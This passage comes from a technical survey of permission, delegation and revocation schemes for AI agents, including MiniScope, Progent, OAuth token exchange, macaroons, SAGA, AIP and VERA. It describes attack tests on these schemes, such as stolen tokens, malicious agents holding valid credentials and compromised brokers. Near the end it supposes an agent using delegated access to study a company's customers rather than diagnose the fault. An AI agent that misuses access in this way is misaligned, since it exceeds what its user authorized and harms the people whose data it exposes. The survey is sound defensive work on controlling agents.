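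An organisation can also look for dangerous combinations of permissions before it deploys anything. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how permissions held by several agents may combine across departments and security domains, and presents this analysis as a way to find configurations that need approval or a redesign. Like Gong and Qian's check of links between systems, it needs information that a supplier may not share. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined permissions and enforcement while the agent runs as the two main gaps that existing mechanisms have not filled.

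### How often a person has to approve

MiniScope and Progent rely on somebody to refuse unreasonable requests, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with several kinds of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A cautious user, played by a language model, had to confirm a quarter as often as with a system that asked about each operation separately.

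Fewer permission questions do not always mean a better system. The simulated user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing any because the agent already had every permission it could ask for. Zhu and colleagues did not test how real people respond.

In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. Users can expect more approval requests when a task involves more changes. If each change has an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about 46% of tasks with ten changes would need at least one approval. The results with automatic approval partly address the worry about tired users, because that setting is equivalent to a user who agrees to everything. Shi and colleagues also tried an attack designed to exploit users' mistakes, and Progent reduced its success substantially but did not eliminate the risk.

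Another way to reduce the number of questions is to let people answer them in advance. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

### The broker as a target

A broker, such as MiniScope, holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. This prevents the agent from copying a credential, passing it to another agent or using it after the session. But a broker that holds the credentials for every service is also worth attacking, as the thefts from Drift showed.

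Zhu and colleagues assume that MiniScope itself is trustworthy, so their tests don't cover what happens when an intruder controls it. They note that it can run on a user's own device, where an intrusion would expose one person's accounts instead of a whole company's. El Helou and colleagues propose a separate small authorization server for each agent application, which would also limit the damage, but they did not test this design against an intrusion.

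If tokens were tied to a key, someone who copied them from the broker without the key could not use them. If the key were kept in hardware that does not release it, even copying all of the broker's files would not be enough. But an intruder who controlled the running broker could still make it sign requests.

Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a scheme that ties the user's approval to an exact description of one operation. The custodian, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. This stops an agent from using approval for one ticket to create another. But a compromised custodian could skip the check and use the credentials directly. The ticketing service could refuse such a request only if it required the user's approval with each request and could verify that approval without relying on the custodian.

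## Can a chain of delegation be checked from one organisation to the next?

A service can check an approval for itself only if evidence of the approval arrives with the request. Checking is harder when the request has passed through several agents, and harder still when those agents belong to different companies.

Suppose the employee in the running example asks the assistant why last night's sales report failed, and the assistant hires a diagnostic agent at an outside engineering firm. The diagnostic agent then asks the reporting supplier for the error report. The supplier knows the employee's company but has never dealt with the engineering firm. It needs to confirm that the employee may see the error report, that the employee authorized the assistant, that the assistant authorized the diagnostic agent, and that neither delegation added permissions.

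### Acting as someone and acting for someone

OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) is a published standard for passing authority along a chain of services. A program gives an authorization server one token and receives another that suits the next service. The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*.

Under impersonation, the diagnostic agent's token identifies only the employee, so the supplier cannot tell the agent from the employee and records that the employee fetched the error report. Under delegation, the token identifies both the employee and the agent acting for them. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, so it need not give the agent more access than a delegation token would. Its main drawback is that nobody can later establish whether the employee or the agent acted.

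South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

1. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is working for.
2. It adds an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token.
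3. It can also specify the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token, which may be narrower than the old one.

In the example, the final token would name the employee as its subject and the diagnostic agent as its actor. The actor field can also represent a chain, so it could include the assistant as an earlier actor. The authorization server decides whether to record the chain, and the standard does not require it to. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) overstates this gap by claiming that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain.

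If the token is signed, the supplier can verify which server issued it and read its subject, actor, scope, audience and expiry, but it cannot verify that the employee asked for anything or that the assistant delegated work to the diagnostic agent. The evidence for those steps went to the authorization server, so the supplier has to rely on what the server put in the token.

The exchange also doesn't create a lasting connection between the old token and the new one. If the company later revokes the assistant's token, the diagnostic agent's token normally keeps working until it expires, unless the organisations have added a way to pass revocations on. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the new token lasts only a minute, which would limit the problem.

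The new token can be too broad if an agent requests several scopes at several services together, because this means requesting every scope at every service. For example, if the diagnostic agent uses one request to seek permission to read reports at the supplier and delete temporary files in a cloud account, it also asks for permission to delete at the supplier. It can avoid this by making two separate requests.

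### Macaroons: limits that a holder can add but not remove

Token exchange needs an authorization server at every step. Macaroons, a type of credential that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described in *Macaroons* (2014), let their holders narrow the permissions they carry without contacting anyone. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code from the message, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code.

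Suppose the supplier has a secret key K and issues the company a macaroon for its reporting data. Each new restriction replaces the signature with a new one, computed using the previous signature as the key.

| Who acts | What they add | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The identifier "7041" | s₀ = HMAC(K, "7041") |
| Assistant | "Read error reports only" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "Read error reports only") |
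| Assistant | "Before 10:15" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "Before 10:15") |
| Diagnostic agent | "Last night's run only" | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "Last night's run only") |

A macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the latest signature. The diagnostic agent receives s₂, so it can calculate s₃ and pass a narrower macaroon to a helper. If it deletes "Before 10:15", the shorter list needs the signature s₁, which the agent cannot calculate from s₂. The supplier recomputes the signatures from K and rejects the altered macaroon. It must also check that the request satisfies every restriction.

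This is attenuation, the rule that each step may narrow authority but never widen it. The mathematics limits the diagnostic agent to the authority the assistant passed on, but it does not ensure that the assistant narrowed that authority appropriately. An assistant that forwards its original macaroon without adding restrictions passes on all the authority the company had.

Macaroons are still bearer credentials, although a restriction can limit use to one network address or device. A restriction can also require fresh proof from another organisation. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, the owner of a private photo emails a link that works only for members of a group at an unrelated service, and each recipient must get proof of membership from that service. The assistant could similarly require fresh proof from the company that the employee's approval still stands. To withdraw the approval,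 the company would stop issuing the proof. Requiring this proof would make the supplier depend on the company's server being available, a dependence that macaroons otherwise avoid.

Only a party with K can verify the signatures, and anyone with K can also forge them. The engineering firm therefore cannot confirm that the macaroon it received is genuine until it presents the macaroon to the supplier. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that removes this limitation. Biscuits, a later kind of token, also use public-key signatures, so any service can check the signatures without being able to forge them.

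### Asking an issuer at each step

| | Ask an issuer at each step | Let each holder add limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the credential | The issuer | Any holder |
| If the issuer is offline | Delegation stops | Delegation continues |
| Changes in company policy | The issuer can apply them at the next step | Existing credentials keep their old limits |
| Withdrawing authority | The issuer refuses further exchanges | Copies work until they expire, unless they require fresh proof |

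South recommends central exchange when one organisation manages the agents, and credentials that holders can narrow when many organisations take part. The OpenID Foundation paper treats revoking credentials of the second kind as a largely unsolved problem. A user can withdraw the first agent's access, but no clear mechanism immediately revokes every credential that other agents have derived from it.

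South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a credential permits, as well as how long it lasts. A token that allows 20 operations stops even a very fast agent after 20 calls, provided someone keeps count. A single supplier can do that easily, but several services that accept the same token would need a shared record.

### Proposals and drafts in late 2026

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the ordinary login token. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. A service that trusts the user's identity provider could then check all three. The design reuses familiar login systems, but the paper notes that users might have to sign in separately for each service.

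Okta's Cross App Access relies on an identity assertion grant. The company's identity provider issues a signed assertion about the employee for a particular outside service. The employee's program presents it to that service's authorization server, which issues an access token. The employee doesn't have to go through a separate approval screen, but the outside service must already trust the identity provider.

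Transaction tokens are meant for a request that passes through several services inside one trust domain. They preserve the identity of the original principal, and a draft for agents adds fields for the actor and the principal. As Prakash points out, the draft does not cover delegation between domains or require each service to receive less authority than the one before. It could show the company's own servers which employee the assistant is working for, but it could not help the supplier with a request from the engineering firm.

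The actor field needs more standardisation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft, says that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use the field across assertions, access tokens and transaction tokens. According to McGuinness's working copy, organisations have to fall back on proprietary conventions. The proposed profile would separate three things that are easy to confuse: the registered program, the person who authorized the action and the agent that carried it out.

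Many of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. A draft is a work in progress and may never become a standard.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A way to put a subject and an actor in a new token | Published standard |
| Framework by South and colleagues | A delegation token signed by the user | Research proposal, January 2025 |
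| Identity assertion grant | A company's assertion that an outside service exchanges for a token | IETF draft, work in progress |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Actor and principal fields for services in one domain | IETF draft, work in progress |
| Actor profile by McGuinness | A common format for the actor field | Individual draft; the April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026 |
| Agentic JWT | Details about the agent in a signed token | Individual draft, work in progress |
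| AIMS | A plan for combining existing identity standards | IETF draft; security sections unfinished in April 2026 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Five areas for future guidance | Concept paper; no implementation guidance by April 2026 |

In their April 2026 review, *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung found that authentication was the most mature part of the field, simple delegation was partly covered and chains of several agents were not covered at all. None of the standards they examined covered an agent's identity from creation to removal. South had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools within one trust domain but may fall short when it works across domains or long after the user has left. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

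### SAGA: a registry that controls contact

Researchers have built and tested some designs that go further. In SAGA (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), users register their agents with a central registry called the Provider and set a policy for who may contact each one.

1. The assistant asks the Provider for permission to contact the diagnostic agent.
2. The Provider checks the diagnostic agent's policy. If it allows the contact, the Provider supplies a one-time key.
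3. The two agents use this key and the assistant's own key to calculate a shared secret.
4. The diagnostic agent issues the assistant a token, encrypted with the secret, that has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The agents then communicate directly, and the diagnostic agent checks the token with each request.

The token is tied to the assistant's key, so another agent cannot use a copy without the assistant's keys. Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack, including expired tokens, stolen tokens and attempts by agents to register copies of themselves. SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long and how often the agent used it.

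That limit depends on the user's settings. One sample policy allows a particular agent 15 one-time keys. If each key gave the agent a token for ten requests, as in the timing tests, it could make 150 requests before the user had to approve more. The user could block the agent sooner, but only after noticing the problem. The protocol added 0.165 seconds to each test task, less than 0.6% of the time taken by even the fastest task.

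SAGA controls contact between two agents at a time. It could establish that the diagnostic agent may contact an agent at the supplier, but not that the employee authorized the request. It also assumes that the Provider follows the rules and that its records are secure. Syros and colleagues leave cooperation between several Providers to future work, so for now both companies would have to trust the same Provider.

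### AIP: a signed chain in one token

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol comes closer to what the supplier needs. For longer chains it uses a Biscuit, a type of token. Each party can add a signed block to it, but nobody can remove one. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, budget, expiry time and maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates then adds a block that identifies the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for delegating.

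In one of Prakash's examples, a person gives a coordinating agent permission to search and send email, with a $5 budget and a 30-minute limit. The coordinator delegates only the search to a specialist, with a $1 budget. The search service checks every signature and confirms that the second block permits no more than the first. If it can obtain the signers' public keys, it doesn't need to consult an authorization server.

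Prakash ran 600 attack attempts, 100 in each of six categories, and AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the categories but missed delegations that exceeded the permitted depth or lacked a stated reason. Only AIP has rules about depth and reasons, so the comparison mainly shows that the software applies AIP's own rules. An agent could satisfy the rule about reasons by giving a meaningless one. In a separate test with two agents, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to a task that took 2.7 seconds, but all the protocol's software ran on one machine.

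The protocol has no working revocation system. It relies on tokens that last less than an hour, so an intruder who copies a token can replay it until it expires. The protocol also limits the budget of each token but doesn't keep a running balance, so a coordinator with $5 could give ten specialists a valid $1 token each. The software that runs the agents has to track the total spent.

### VERA: withdrawing one delegation

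Agents can also share helpers, so delegations can form a network instead of a chain. Suppose the company's finance agent also uses the same diagnostic agent for another job, and the diagnostic agent has passed work to a log reader at a third firm. If the company withdraws the assistant's delegation, a system that cancels everything below it would stop the diagnostic agent and the log reader, although the finance agent still needs them. But if their permissions came only through the assistant, a system that can cancel permissions only inside the company would leave both with their permissions.

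Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access. Let G be the network of delegations and reach(G) the agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken path of valid delegations. If someone withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

The backslash means "without". A program finds every agent with a valid path, removes the delegation and searches again. Any agent found in the first search but not the second loses its authority. VERA supplies signed evidence that lets another organisation check the result without consulting a central server.

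Simultaneous withdrawals have to be processed together. If the company withdraws the assistant's and the finance agent's delegations at once, and the effect of each withdrawal is calculated separately, the diagnostic agent will appear to keep its authority through the other delegation, even though both are gone. In nearly 40,000 tests on random networks, combining separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority about 21% of the time.

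Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of software agents in 25 combinations of workflow and input. Agents shared a helper in 13 combinations, and in 8 of these the sharing crossed an organisational boundary. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid delegation. VERA preserved the agent's access every time, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation always removed it. Revocation limited to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary. VERA's perfect score was guaranteed because the comparison uses VERA's own definition of the right answer, so the other methods' failures are the more useful result. The workflows were controlled examples and do not show how often companies share agents.

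Under this definition, an agent stays active as long as any valid path remains. So after the company withdraws the assistant's delegation, the diagnostic agent could continue the employee's task under the authority it holds from the finance agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, and Ibrahim and Li's rules for agents have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different definition. The supplier would have to check both whether the agent has a valid delegation and which delegation the request relies on.

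VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. Liu and colleagues suggest adding the delivery delay to the token's lifetime when estimating how many operations could follow a revocation. With a one-minute delay, the assistant's five-minute token would allow 24 calls instead of 20. VERA does not deal with organisations that sign conflicting evidence.

### Does a valid chain show what the user wanted?

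Every signature in the chain remains valid even if the diagnostic agent uses its access to study the company's customers instead of the fault. Otsuka and colleagues treat checking an agent's intent as an unsolved problem, because a credential can establish what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. Prakash accepts this limit and says AIP does not protect against misuse of permitted tools.

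The initial choice of permissions matters just as much. Some systems use a language model to derive them from the user's request. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this choice from attenuation, which only prevents later agents from expanding the permissions. If the model grants too much in the first block, the agents can pass on the excess without breaking any rule.

Designers of payment systems have gone furthest in linking authority to a particular action. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, the user signs an instruction and later signs the specific purchase the agent has found. If the user approved the task in advance, the agent can authorize the purchase itself, provided the purchase meets the instruction's conditions exactly. The seller then has evidence of what the user accepted as well as which agent the user trusted.

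*Provable Authority* (2026) adds a check against the organisation's current record of who may authorize what. Before issuing a single-use credential, the system reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the total limit. This would stop two purchasing agents from each buying an item when the user wanted only one, and would fix the budget problem in AIP.

Purchases suit this approach because an item, a price and a seller describe most of what matters. A task such as "Find out why the report failed" can't be described this way, and the user may not know which steps are reasonable. For open-ended tasks, South and colleagues recommend strict limits on the resources an agent can reach and treat written descriptions of the task as guidance. They argue that narrow permissions reduce the harm an agent can do if it misunderstands its task or someone tricks it, but they do not claim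 that this proves intent.

### Weak links and different meanings

A chain also depends on each party keeping its keys secure. An intruder who steals the assistant's key can add a valid block for their own agent, and every later signature will then depend on a delegation the company never made. In AIP, that agent still cannot exceed the assistant's permissions, so the theft damages the record of who acted more than the limit on what they can do. With token exchange, an intruder who controls the authorization server can issue tokens with any permissions the server could grant, as the SolarWinds intruders did with forged assertions.

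AIP's way of finding keys is also vulnerable if an intruder takes over an organisation's website. The organisation publishes its agent's public key there in a signed document, and the intruder can replace the key and sign the document with the new one. Prakash argues that the signature would expose a forged document, but that works only if the supplier already knows the genuine key.

The service at the end of a delegation chain may not check anything, and signing the chain makes no difference if that service also accepts requests that have no signed chain. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers in which every server lacked authentication.

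Even a careful service may interpret a permission differently from the company that granted it. AIP can confirm that "search" is one of the permissions in "search and email", but not that both companies mean the same thing by "search". If the supplier's error reports include customer records, permission to read the reports may disclose far more than the employee expected, even though each step of the delegation narrowed the permissions.

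South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent state how it interprets a permission before it starts. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands the permission as read-only access to the 2025 transactions, limited to the total amount and vendor name. The user or the project management agent then approves this version, and the system logs it. This would expose some misunderstandings early, but they concede that people can overlook subtle errors in a translated policy. The receiving agent's organisation also has to enforce the version it agreed to.

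### Who learns about the chain?

A complete chain would show the supplier which employee reported the fault and that the company uses an outside engineering firm. In AIP, it would also include the stated reason for each delegation. These details help an investigator after an incident, but the supplier could use them to learn about the company's staff, partners and problems.

Central services can collect even more information. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track an agent's activity across many services, and SAGA's Provider can see which agents contact each other. VERA avoids sending the whole delegation network with each proof, but in tests its proofs were still about two-thirds the size of the full record.

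One remedy is to give the employee a different pseudonym at each service so that two suppliers cannot combine their records. Another is selective disclosure, which uses cryptography to prove one fact, such as permission to read an error report, without revealing the rest. South sees significant problems in reconciling these methods with accountability and in fitting them into existing identity standards.

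More simply, the company could check the full chain itself and give the diagnostic agent a token that shows the supplier only which action the company permits. The company would keep the complete record in case of a dispute. This protects the employee and the engineering firm, but the supplier again has to trust the company's check of every earlier step.
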